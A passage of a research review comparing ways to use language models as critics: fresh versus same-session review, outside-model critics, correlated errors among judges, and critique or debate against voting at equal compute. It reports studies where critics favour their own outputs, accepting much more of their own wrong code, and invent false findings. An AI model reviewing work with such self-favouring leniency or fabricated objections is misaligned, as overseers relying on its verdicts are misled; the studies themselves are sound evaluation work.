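*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026), a follow-up, used the same artifacts and model but put every review in a new session and wrote the prompts in Korean. One group of critics reviewed each artifact once. The others had a second round, with different information available. The table gives averages per artifact.

| Rounds | What the critic sees in round 2 | Planted errors found (of 5) | False findings | F1 |
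|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | | 2.64 | 5.23 | 37.6% |
| Two | Artifact and earlier questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 29.3% |
| Two | Artifact, questions and author's answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 30.3% |
| Two | Artifact only | 3.10 | 9.70 | 26.3% |

With questions and answers, false findings rose by 62%. Recall also rose, from 53% to 61% by the study's own figures, although Song's later paper says it did not improve. The critics found one more planted error for about every eight extra false findings.

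According to Song, a critic finds the easy errors in the first round and makes up new ones when asked to look again. In one review, the second round added seven findings, only one of which was genuine. The author's answers also distracted some critics. In a pilot, three of one critic's four new findings were complaints about the answers rather than the artifact.

The scoring exaggerates the loss somewhat, because it penalizes the critic each time it reports the same error again. A critic that can't see the earlier findings will repeat many of them. If the repeats are left out, the averages give an F1 of about 41% for one round and 35% for two rounds with the artifact only, so the gap is about half its original size.

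This follow-up weakens the one result that held up in *Cross-Context Review*. A second round lowered F1 even when every session was new, so the second same-session review may have scored badly because it was a second round, regardless of what the conversation contained. Comparing single reviews from each condition avoids that problem, but the difference there was 1.5 points and uncertain.

A single fresh review also scored differently in the two studies, with an F1 of 28.6% in the first and 37.6% in the second, although both used the same model and artifacts. Song attributes the difference to a better matching program. But the critics also listed about twice as many findings in the second study, 9.3 compared with 4.5, and matching can't explain that. The nine-point difference in F1 is larger than any difference between conditions in the first study. No other group seems to have published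 a replication of either experiment.

A second fresh review may still be useful if it has a different focus. Song had new sessions review the draft of *Cross-Context Review* itself. The first found 15 errors, including numbers in the abstract that contradicted the tables. A later one checked the references and found that seven of the 15 entries had invented or incorrect author names. This is an anecdote with no same-session review for comparison, but the errors were real.

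### What an earlier check does to the threshold

Mazaheri and Mazaheri (August 2026) controlled the context much more tightly. Their critics judged step-by-step math solutions that people had already marked as correct or incorrect. In the main condition, the context also contained a completed exchange about a different problem, in which the model had checked a solution and then responded to a request to correct it. The request to judge the new solution was byte-for-byte identical in every condition.

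Any earlier exchange might affect a critic, so the experiment included a control exchange of the same length in which the model only restated a problem in its own words. Compared with that control, the check-and-repair exchange reduced false rejections by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points. False rejections fell in all 15 combinations of three models and five wordings.

The next table compares critics with and without an earlier exchange, for the main wording. Both d′ and c are calculated from the rates.

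| Model | Wrong solutions rejected | Correct solutions rejected | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.8% → 90.5% | 18.5% → 15.7% | 2.2 → 2.3 | −0.22 → −0.15 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 90.1% → 88.5% | 23.2% → 19.7% | 2.0 → 2.1 | −0.28 → −0.17 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 96.9% → 95.7% | 69.1% → 62.6% | 1.4 → 1.4 | −1.18 → −1.02 |

All three models became less likely to object to right and wrong solutions alike, and their ability to tell the two apart hardly changed. The criterion rose in all 15 combinations, and 13 of the increases remained significant after statistical correction. Sensitivity rose slightly in 13 combinations, but none of those increases remained significant. The design could only detect a change in sensitivity about twice as large as a change in the criterion, so a small improvement in judgement remains possible.

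The extra leniency is an improvement if the objections it removes are mistaken. One of the researchers read 50 of Ministral's false rejections, sampled from the condition with no earlier exchange, and judged 41 of them wrong. Eight were defensible on a stricter reading, and one revealed a mistake in the benchmark's label. In one of the 41, Ministral described a multiplication as correct but criticized its "unit isolation". The average of the detection rate and the acceptance rate for correct solutions rose in all 15 combinations, significantly in six.

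That benefit may not extend to better critics. When the researchers let the two Qwen models reason before answering, false rejections fell to about 6% even without an earlier exchange. Adding the exchange lowered the rate by a little over one point, but the average of the two rates no longer rose measurably. The exchange also doesn't always reduce false rejections. It raised them by 1.6 points for one of two Gemma models that the researchers had set aside before the main experiment, whose verdicts hardly responded to instructions to be strict or lenient.

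These results predict that, in a system that checks and repairs many answers in one conversation, starting a new session would make the critic stricter. It would catch slightly more errors but also reject more correct answers, which would add to the problem if the critic already rejects too many.

Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, found that earlier verdicts had the opposite effect. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready for production, either at the start of a conversation or after 5 to 50 similar judgements. When most of the earlier answers were "no", the models were more likely to answer "no", and likewise for "yes". The average shift was about five percentage points, and roughly twice that for questions a model had answered inconsistently at the start of a conversation.

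On that account, a critic should be harsher after an earlier check has reported an error. Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested this with exchanges about wrong solutions. Ministral became a further four to six points more lenient, while the other two models showed no consistent difference. The results may conflict because the set-ups differed. Temkit's models had seen a run of verdicts, and nobody had asked them to repair anything.

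Temkit recommends a fresh context for every item, which is sensible if the same work should get the same verdict wherever it comes in the queue. However, the experiment measured how far verdicts moved, and a more consistent critic may not be more accurate.

Neither study found that the length of the context caused the problem. Five earlier judgements had as much effect as 50, and the exchange in which the model only restated a problem made no clear difference to two of the three critics. Anthropic's *Best practices* for its coding agent warns that performance degrades as the context window fills, but a working session of several hours is far longer than anything in these experiments.

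### Context that biases and context that informs

A new session removes the earlier verdicts, the author's justifications and the abandoned ideas, which can sway a critic without bearing on whether the work is correct. But it also removes the request, the requirements and the surrounding code, and correctness often depends on these.

In a teaching example from Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, a reviewer objects that part of a web page fetches its data every time the page is drawn. The objection is sound because the project's plan requires the page to store the data, since the service behind it allows only 50 requests a second. A critic who saw only the changed lines would have no reason to object. A critic who hasn't been given the requirements can also reject correct work, since Jin and Chen found that critics sometimes invent requirements.

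A case at Anthropic points the same way, though less clearly. A bug in the company's coding agent got past several human and automated reviews. When Anthropic later gave its review tool the other code repositories it needed, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the weaker Opus 4.6 missed it even with the extra context.

Song's results on whether seeing the request helps are less clear. The subagent that saw it did worse than the critic that saw only the artifact, but the difference was not significant across runs. Withholding the requirements from other companies' models had mixed effects. Many of the planted errors were also visible in the artifact itself, such as a presentation crediting a technology to the wrong company, which is wrong whatever the user asked for. A better test would use errors where the model does the wrong task well.

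A developer who wants to keep only the useful context might have the old session write a summary for the new one, but a summary can include an idea and omit that it was rejected. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) suggests that summarizing doesn't fully remove the influence of earlier ideas. It examined dialogues in which a correction should have made the model give up an earlier hypothesis. Replacing the history with a summary raised the rate of successful answers but also increased the influence of that hypothesis.

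Removing a model's earlier replies from the context may be safer than removing the user's messages. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), researchers replaced all of a model's earlier replies in real conversations with one-sentence summaries. This cut the context to roughly an eighth of its length, and the quality of the next reply often stayed about the same. The researchers also saw errors in earlier replies carry over into later ones. The study tested ordinary replies, not criticism, but a critic could also keep the user's instructions and omit most of the model's explanations.

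*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a more selective method, in which a model removes the biasing information from the conversation and can pass everything else to a copy of itself. This requires knowing in advance which information is biasing, which is easy when a user has stated an opinion but much harder when the problem is a plausible mistake in the reasoning.

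### Long coding sessions

The best evidence for starting afresh after hours of work comes from coding agents. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex agent three hard tasks that each involved rebuilding an existing program. The agent could run the original program and compare outputs, but it could not see the tests used to score it.

After 8 to 12 hours, when progress had slowed, the researchers continued from the same code in two ways. In one, the agent resumed its old conversation, which the software compacted automatically when it grew too long. In the other, the agent began with an empty conversation and switched to a new one every three hours. The researchers tested both approaches on all three tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol.

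The fresh sessions were ahead during the first hour in all six comparisons, but the final scores were close in five. The exception was GPT-6.1 Sol on a program that displays differences between files. The resumed session spent its first hour checking only syntax highlighting, the one item still open in its notes. Six hours later, it still passed the same tests. The fresh sessions read the notes and the manual, tried a wide range of options and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour.

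The fresh sessions in this experiment lost the conversation but kept the code, the notes and the original program, so they still had the information they needed. They seem to have done better because they checked different things, rather than because they judged the same thing more accurately. Lyu and colleagues compare a fresh session to a random restart that frees a stuck search, but they don't settle on a cause. They ran only a few sessions, all with Codex, and measured how well the agents continued building. An agent that only has to accept or reject finished work may gain less from starting again, because it has no long search to get stuck in.

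## Does a different model help?

If errors survive a fresh review because the critic shares the generator's blind spots, we would expect only a different model to catch them. Outside critics do catch some errors that the original model misses, but it is harder to tell how much of this is because they are different rather than better. The most capable models also share many of their mistakes.

### What independence is worth

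Suppose that two critics each miss 40% of wrong answers. If their misses are independent, both miss the same answer 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so together they catch 84%. If they tend to miss the same answers, the share that both miss is

0.16 + 0.24ρ

where ρ is the correlation between their misses and 0.24 is 0.4 × 0.6. At a correlation of 1 they miss the same 40%, and the second critic is useless.

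Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had three leading models from different companies pick the better of two responses, and found an average correlation of 0.56 between the models' errors. With that correlation, our two critics would together catch 71% of wrong answers. The second critic would add 11 percentage points, instead of the 24 it would add if their errors were independent.

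A system that acts on either critic's objection also acts on the false rejections of both. If each critic rejects 20% of right answers, two independent critics together reject 36%, and two critics with a correlation of 0.56 reject 27%. Independence raises both false rejections and error detection, but it raises detection more. The pair's sensitivity (d′) is 1.35 with independent critics and 1.15 with correlated ones, compared with 1.1 for one critic alone. A study that counts only the errors caught will therefore overstate the benefit of a second critic.

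### Song's outside critics

In October 2026 Song published a test of outside critics on the artifacts from *Cross-Context Review*, which contain 150 planted errors. The critics were GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each reviewed every artifact three times with the original request and three times without it. Including the four earlier same-model conditions, there were ten conditions and 900 sessions. Song excluded 44 sessions because the call had failed or the records were doubtful. The table gives F1 scores for critics in new sessions.

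| Critic | Request and artifact | Artifact only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 27.0% |

No outside critic differed significantly from Claude when Claude was given only the artifact in a fresh session. With 30 artifacts, the test could easily have missed a real difference of three or four points, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.4 and Claude are equally good.

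Claude and GPT-5.4 found partly different errors. In the first run, Claude found 56 of the planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Their overlap, the number of errors both found as a share of those either found, was 41.2%. Averaged over all pairs of runs, the overlap was 46.1%, about six points below the 52.2% average for two fresh sessions of Claude. Claude's reviews in the original conversation overlapped with its fresh ones by 59.9%, so changing the session made no visible difference to which errors Claude found.

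Together, one review by each model found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude, a significant difference. If the two models' misses had been independent, the mixed pair would have found 64%. The shortfall corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between their misses.

The mixed pair includes a model that is both different from Claude and stronger. A single review by GPT-5.4 found 64 errors, as many as two reviews by Claude. On the 29 artifacts where no session failed, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%, a difference that could be due to chance (95% interval −2.1 to 10.3 points). On these figures, a developer could get about ten points of the mixed pair's 14-point gain over two Claude reviews by using GPT-5.4 twice. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the closest to a different critic of equal ability, since it scored about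 as well as Claude on the same prompt. Adding it as a third reviewer raised coverage only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

The headline comparison also comes from Claude's best run, in which it found 56 errors, compared with 37 and 29 in the other two. Across runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of errors and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%, so mixed pairs keep their advantage, though at a lower level. Some of that advantage may come from the scoring program's trouble with Claude's English reviews.

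Which critic did better depended on the task. Claude had the highest F1 on code (40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4), but on tutorials all six outside conditions beat all four same-model ones. About 9% of the outside critics' false findings seem to have come from gaps in their own knowledge, usually when they insisted that one of Claude's features or tools didn't exist.

Song also reanalysed published reviews of answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2, with Claude 3 Opus as the outside critic. One review by Claude and one by the model that wrote the answers together caught about as many errors as two reviews by that model (a difference of 0.5 points). Wherever the mixed pair caught more errors, it also rejected more right answers, so Claude may only have had a different threshold for rejecting answers.

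### Accurate models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On another with 349 models, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

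Models agreed more when they came from the same company or shared an architecture. Even after accounting for both factors, pairs of more accurate models agreed more than pairs of less accurate ones. This complicates the choice of an outside critic, because the obvious candidates are the best models from other companies. Some of this agreement may be harmless. Accurate models fail mainly on questions with a very tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key, and they would agree on those without sharing any deeper flaw.

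Work from 2026 mostly confirms the problem with newer models that act as judges. Hossain and colleagues compared three judges, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Leading models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as three versions of Google's Gemini were with each other (0.40). Adjusting for how hard each item was for smaller models hardly changed the result.

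The correlation between leading models and small open models was only 0.07, so a small model is a very different critic from a leading one, but also a much weaker one. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the panel's independent information. The larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, still below the 93.3% of GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the loss as a number of independent judges. With k judges and an average error correlation of ρ, that number is

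k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Nine models from seven families had a correlation of 0.39 when they judged whether one sentence follows from another, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more such models can't raise that figure above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Together, the nine matched their best member on one dataset and did worse on two. People often disagree about these items, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern on legal questions, where models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

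These figures come from models acting as judges or taking tests. A critic that reads a full solution has more information, so two models that would choose the same wrong option might still notice a bad step in each other's reasoning. Song's experiment, which did involve full reviews, found a correlation of about 0.3, lower than most of these figures.

### Is the outside critic different or just stronger?

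Lu and colleagues estimated how much accuracy a generator gains if it keeps producing answers until a critic accepts one. The gain was largest when the critic came from another model family and smallest when the generator was its own critic. Across 108 pairs from different families, the gain was smaller when the two models' solutions were more alike, because critics accepted more of the wrong answers.

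This supports the independence explanation, but the comparison doesn't hold ability constant. A strong model checking other families' work is often checking weaker models, whose answers leave more room for improvement. Their errors may also be easier to spot. In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught mistakes most easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three.

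A gain over the generator may also come only from the critic's own ability to answer the question. Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, therefore compared each reviewed answer with what the stronger of the two models achieved alone. They formed 48 pairs from 12 open models and had each model in a pair review the other, giving 96 combinations. The reviewer read the generator's full response and wrote the final answer, so it was both critic and reviser. The questions covered mathematics, general knowledge, programming and reasoning.

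When Qwen3-8B reviewed Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics, accuracy rose by 33.2 points, but Qwen3-8B was another 6.4 points more accurate when it answered the questions without seeing Llama's work. The table shows how typical this result was.

| | Stronger model reviews | Weaker model reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better than the generator alone | 42 of 48 | 8 of 48 |
| Significantly better than the stronger model alone | 1 of 48 | 8 of 48 |
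| Average change from the stronger model alone | −3.1 points | −1.6 points |

Zhang and Shrestha also cite a programming experiment by Xiang and colleagues. When Claude reviewed the work of OpenAI's Codex, the pass rate rose from 71.6% to 89.7%, but Claude alone scored 91.4%.

The weaker model correctly answered some questions that the stronger one got wrong. On average, the share of questions that at least one of the two got right was 7.5 points higher than the stronger model's accuracy alone. Review lost most of this potential gain because reviewers tended to adopt the answer they were shown. On questions that the reviewer got right alone and the generator got wrong, the final answer was right only 40% of the time when the stronger model reviewed, and 17% when the weaker one did.

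Two models with different training don't give independent judgements once one has read the other's answer. For example, one question was how many numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. The correct answer is 11, because these numbers are the squares of the primes up to 31. Llama listed the primes only up to 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B answered 11 on its own, but when it reviewed Llama's answer, it worked out the correct limit for the primes, then copied Llama's incomplete list and answered 10.

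Zhang and Shrestha's models had at most 72 billion parameters, and nearly all of them answered without extended reasoning. In two tests that allowed such reasoning, models reviewing an answer still scored about three points lower than when they answered alone. Leading models might be less likely to adopt a wrong answer. The reviewers also had to produce the final answer, which gave them more opportunity to copy than a critic that only accepts or rejects answers.

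### When the critic is weaker

A weaker reviewer significantly lowered the generator's accuracy in 22 of Zhang and Shrestha's 48 combinations. This was more common when the two models were far apart in accuracy, occurring in 10 of the 13 combinations with a gap of at least 14 points but only 12 of the 35 with a smaller gap. In the worst case, Qwen3-8B's programming accuracy fell 12 points when Llama-3.2-3B reviewed its work.

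Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. The marker gave too much credit to weaker models, whose mistakes it often shared, and too little to stronger ones, because it marked correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. A critic that checks work by solving the problem again will have the same difficulty.

Zhang and Shrestha came closest to testing models of equal ability but different training in their 26 pairs less than eight points apart, and the results were mixed. Review by the slightly weaker model beat the stronger one in seven pairs and did significant harm in seven. The successful pairs differed from the harmful ones mainly in how well the reviewer left right answers alone. When only the generator was right, the final answer stayed right 92% of the time in the successful pairs and 72% in the harmful ones. The two groups hardly differed in how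 many errors the reviewers corrected.

A weak critic can also leave the answers unchanged, as the weakest of Tanveer's critics did while doubling the number of tokens used. Sometimes a weak critic helps. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a model that solved 40% of competition problems raised a stronger model's score from 71.67% to 75.00%, a gain of two problems in 60. The stronger model did the revising, so it could ignore bad advice, which seems safer than letting the weaker model write the final answer.

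### One critic, several authors

Another way to hold ability constant is to keep the critic the same and change whose work it judges. *Verification Mirage* did this with six models that answer questions about medical images. Each judged the same set of wrong answers in a fresh context, without knowing which model had written them. *Verification Mirage* adjusted for how lenient each critic was and how convincing each model's errors were, and still found that all six were more likely to accept their own errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. A critic that accepts half of other models' errors would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

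Shared blind spots can explain this, but the conversation and an authorship label can't, since the critic saw neither. When the models answered the question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they repeated the same error, or one compatible with it, in 79% of cases.

Every answer in that comparison was wrong, so it can't show whether critics judge other models' work better or just more harshly. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) included right answers as well. Ten current models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code drawn from all ten models. Half of the pieces were correct according to hidden tests. The critics could write and run their own tests, and they did not know which model had written the code.

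Three of the critics were OpenAI models, and each was more lenient with its own code than with other models' code. Each accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong code, compared with 37% to 52% of other models', and rejected 14% to 34% of its own correct code, compared with 45% to 61% of other models'. They were as strict with one another's code as with code from non-OpenAI models. When the code came from another model, these critics caught about 30 more of every 100 wrong programs but also rejected nearly 30 more of every 100 correct ones, so they were mostly stricter rather than better at telling correct code from wrong.

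The same experiment allows a rough comparison of critics from different families with similar coding ability. GPT-6 Astra completed 53.2% of long programming projects and Claude Fable 5 completed 51.5%. As critics, GPT-6 Astra rejected about 60% of wrong programs and 58% of correct ones, while Claude Fable 5 rejected about 7% and 1%. Replacing one with the other would greatly change how much work was sent back for revision, but neither was very good at telling wrong programs from correct ones. The best of the ten critics, Claude Opus 5.5, rejected 23% of wrong programs and 8% of correct ones.

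## Does the gain come from added compute?

A critic requires at least one more call, and acting on its objections requires another. A developer could instead use those calls to attempt the question again and keep the most common answer. On questions with short answers, this kind of voting has matched or beaten most of the debate and critic methods that researchers have compared with it at equal compute. Voting is harder to apply to proofs and long programs, so the case for a critic is stronger there.

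### Calls, tokens and cost

One round of critique and revision takes three calls, two rounds take five and three take seven, so each is compared with a vote (self-consistency) among the same number of samples. In the first section's worked example, the loop lowered a strong generator's accuracy from 90% to 89.4% and raised a weak one's from 60% to 69.6%. Suppose each generator has the same chance of success on every question. With two possible answers, a vote among three samples gives 97.2% for the strong generator and 64.8% for the weak one. If wrong answers instead never coincide and ties are broken at random, the weak generator reaches 74.4%. Real models gain less from voting because they get some questions wrong nearly every time.

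Methods that make the same number of calls can use different numbers of tokens. Suppose a question has 100 tokens, an answer 300 and a critique 200. The critic reads the question and the answer, and the reviser reads both of those and the critique. The last row of the table gives the cost in units of one token read by the model, assuming that a generated token costs five times as much.

| Measure | One round of critique and revision | One sample | Samples for the same budget |
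|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Generated tokens | 800 | 300 | 2.7 |
| All tokens | 1,900 | 400 | 4.8 |
| Cost | 5,100 | 1,600 | 3.2 |

Counting only generated tokens therefore favours the loop, and counting all tokens favours voting. Voting is also faster, since the model can generate the samples in parallel.

The gap between calls and tokens is wider in a debate, where several copies of a model answer, read each other's answers and answer again. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for it. If K agents each answer in T rounds, and from the second round on they read the others' previous answers, the debate uses as many tokens as

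KT + (T − 1)·K(K − 1)·r

independent samples, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one sample. Five agents and three rounds make 15 calls, but with r = 0.5 they use as many tokens as 35 samples.

### Debate against a vote

The original experiment on this kind of debate compared three debating agents with a vote among three answers, although the debate used more calls. Huang and colleagues repeated it in 2023 with GPT-3.5 on all of GSM8K, comparing debate and voting at equal numbers of responses. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

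| Responses | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% (one round) |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% (two rounds) |

The debate scored less than a point above the three-answer vote and five points below the nine-answer vote. It also used more tokens than the nine-answer vote, since nine debate responses use as many tokens as 18 samples under the token counts assumed above.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate among five agents with a vote on the answers they gave before debating. The vote always used less compute, since it needed only five calls and two rounds of debate added ten more. Across seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% with a single answer, 76.9% with the vote and 73.8% with the best form of debate. The corresponding averages for Llama-3.1-8B were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%.

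Much of Qwen's result comes from one set of arithmetic problems, on which the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. Without that set, the vote averages 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. For Llama, the vote still leads by more than two points without it. These figures suggest that debate did Qwen little harm on the other problems, but that its ten extra calls added almost nothing.

These agents were identical copies, and none had the job of critic. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five debate methods, some with more distinct roles, in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*). They ran the methods with four models on nine benchmarks and gave each method about six calls. No method beat a single step-by-step answer in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. With GPT-4o-mini, voting beat all five methods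 on five of the seven benchmarks where a vote was possible. It also made better use of additional tokens.

Debate still did poorly when the agents had separate roles. In one method, an agent proposes an answer, a second opposes it and a third judges. GPT-4o-mini scored 51.9% on competition mathematics this way, against 72.9% for a single step-by-step answer. Three of the five methods, including this one, corrected many wrong answers but also made many right ones wrong, while the other two did less of both. Another method, AgentVerse, did better than a single answer on HumanEval (85.6% against 78.1%), but it ran the programs, which gave it external feedback.

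Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing models instead. When each agent's replies came at random from GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B, the best debate averaged 76.7% over nine benchmarks, compared with 72.5% for single answers, averaged across the two models. But GPT-4o-mini, the stronger model, averaged 77.0% with single answers on the same benchmarks, so one call to it did as well as a debate between the two.

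### Why debate among copies may change nothing

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, an agent assigns a weight to each possible answer and chooses an answer with probability proportional to its weight. Each time it sees another agent give an answer, it adds one to that answer's weight.

Let A be the agent's total weight and p its chance of answering correctly, so the right answer has weight A·p. If the agents it listens to are right with the same average chance p, then n of their answers will include n·p right ones on average. The agent's expected chance after the round is

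(A·p + n·p) / (A + n) = p

Some debates move an agent towards the correct answer and others away from it, but on average its belief in that answer doesn't change. A quantity like this, whose expected next value equals its present value, is called a martingale. The benefit of having several agents therefore comes from the initial vote.

The proof rests on two assumptions. The first is that the other agents' average belief in the right answer equals the agent's own, which holds at the start for identical copies that all see one another's answers. The second is that agents update by counting answers, so a right answer and a wrong one influence them equally. Criticism is supposed to break the second assumption, because a sound objection should persuade more often than a bad one. The theorem therefore applies to debates in which the arguments make no difference. The debates in Choi and colleagues'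 experiments seem to have been close to this, since the average accuracy of the individual agents stayed roughly flat from round to round.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi instead assumes fixed probabilities that a debate round corrects a wrong agent or misleads a correct one. Under this assumption, debate has a break-even accuracy, as the critique loop does.

When Choi and colleagues made agents keep a correct answer once they had given it, Qwen's score on formal logic after five rounds of debate rose from 50.0% to 68.3%. This method requires knowing the correct answer in advance. A practical substitute, in which agents keep any answer that matches the majority, raised the average for two-round debates from 73.3% to 76.3%, still slightly below the plain majority vote.

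A debate can also lower the accuracy of the final vote while leaving each agent's accuracy unchanged, because agents that copy one another make the same mistakes. In an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi with Llama-3.1-8B, five debating agents ended with the same wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

### Equal token budgets

In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) tested the critique loop, debate and several other methods on open models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The models solved 150 problems from GSM8K and 150 from a set of competition mathematics. For each method, Mirzaei counted all the tokens the model generated, including critiques, and compared the method's accuracy with that of a vote using the same number of tokens.

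No method was reliably better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons. In all 18 comparisons where the model inspected its own output, it scored below the vote. Ten of those losses were statistically significant individually, and two remained so after correcting for the number of comparisons. With the largest model, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion that always retried scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below the vote. Mirzaei's count excludes the tokens a model reads, so counting all tokens would probably have made the losses larger.

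Mirzaei had the model write eight answers and choose the best, then compared its choice with the most common of the eight. Both methods used the same samples, so sampling can't explain the difference between them. With the smallest model, the most common answer beat the model's choice by 8.0 and 11.3 points on the two benchmarks. With the largest, it led by only 2.0 and 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. Models that are better judges may eventually outperform the most common answer, but the largest model tested is still small by current standards. The losses from rewriting did not disappear in the same way with the largest model.

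Reasoning models can also spend tokens on one longer train of thought. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with teams on questions that required linking several facts. Both had the same cap on thinking tokens, which exclude prompts and final answers. In one team, two debaters answered and criticised each other before another model call settled the answer. In another, a skeptic looked for pitfalls while other agents solved the problem. The table gives average accuracy for four models on two datasets.

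| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Debate | Team with a skeptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 36.3% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 38.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.3% |

At 100 tokens, the models barely reasoned. At 1,000, splitting the budget hurt the teams, but they had caught up at 10,000. The caps were upper limits, and the single agents used fewer tokens than the teams, so the comparison may understate how well single agents perform with equal compute. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception on the harder dataset, where debate led by three to five points at every cap from 500 tokens up. It tends to stop thinking well before it reaches its cap, so debate may have helped simply by making it think more.

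Tran and Kiela argue from information theory that a message between agents can't contain more information about the answer than the full context its sender had. A single agent that uses its context perfectly therefore loses nothing by working alone. Real models don't use their context perfectly, and when they replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones, a team of agents that worked through the question in steps overtook the single agent.

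*Think More or Read More?* (2026) reports that debate beat one long train of thought when both generated the same number of tokens. In its analysis, though, voting did as well as debate or better. The choice of baseline therefore matters, because debate may beat one long attempt and still lose to a vote among several short ones.

The main counterexample is *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026). It estimated each method's computing time from its operations and memory transfers, and tested Llama-3.1-70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. A single answer scored 64.3%. With up to about 20 times as much compute, voting reached 68.7%, debate reached 70.0%, and a mixture of agents, in which each layer of calls reads and combines the previous layer's answers, reached 71.4%.

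Each of these figures has a margin of error of nearly three points, and they are the best results among many configurations tested on the same questions. Debate's 1.3-point lead could easily be chance. The mixture's 2.7-point lead is more convincing, but its agents combine answers and none acts as a critic. Self-refinement, the only method with an explicit critique step, did worse than a single answer despite using more compute.

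Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compiled results from nine studies, including most of those above. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single answer, but in 53 of these it no longer led when compared with a vote or another sampled method. Across 474 comparisons with sampled or resource-matched baselines, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this average doesn't represent the whole literature. The same paper also reports a new experiment in which five copies of Llama-3.1-8B debated 250 MMLU-Pro questions. The debate scored 56.7% using about 19,600 tokens per question, while a vote among 16 samples scored about 58% using 14,000. The difference in scores could be chance, but the debate used 40% more tokens.

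### Teams with tools

Agents that browse, write files or run programs may gain more from dividing the work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations on six benchmarks. They held tools, prompts and the maximum total number of iterations constant, but not the number of tokens. They report overheads of 58% to 515% for the teams relative to a single agent.

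The results depended on the task. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. On a planning task in Minecraft, the same kind of team lowered it from 56.8% to 28.2%. Teams were also slightly worse at fixing real software problems, but each configuration was tested on only 20 tasks.

The coordinator checks the other agents' work, so this design is the closest of the four to a separate critic. Kim and colleagues credit this check with keeping errors from spreading. But the coordinator also divides up the task, and the gains on financial tasks may come from agents researching different sources in parallel. The study also had no voting baseline, because the team without communication only joined its members' outputs together.

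Communication has an advantage over voting when agents know different things. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi built puzzles in which each agent saw only part of the evidence, and the part they all shared pointed to a wrong answer. Agents solved 18.2% of these puzzles by debating and 1.0% by voting with nearly the same number of tokens. Both rates are below the 25% expected from guessing, while one agent with all the evidence solved 92.5% in a single call. A critic with information the generator lacks may justify the extra tokens, but giving the generator that information can take fewer.

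### Work that is hard to put to a vote

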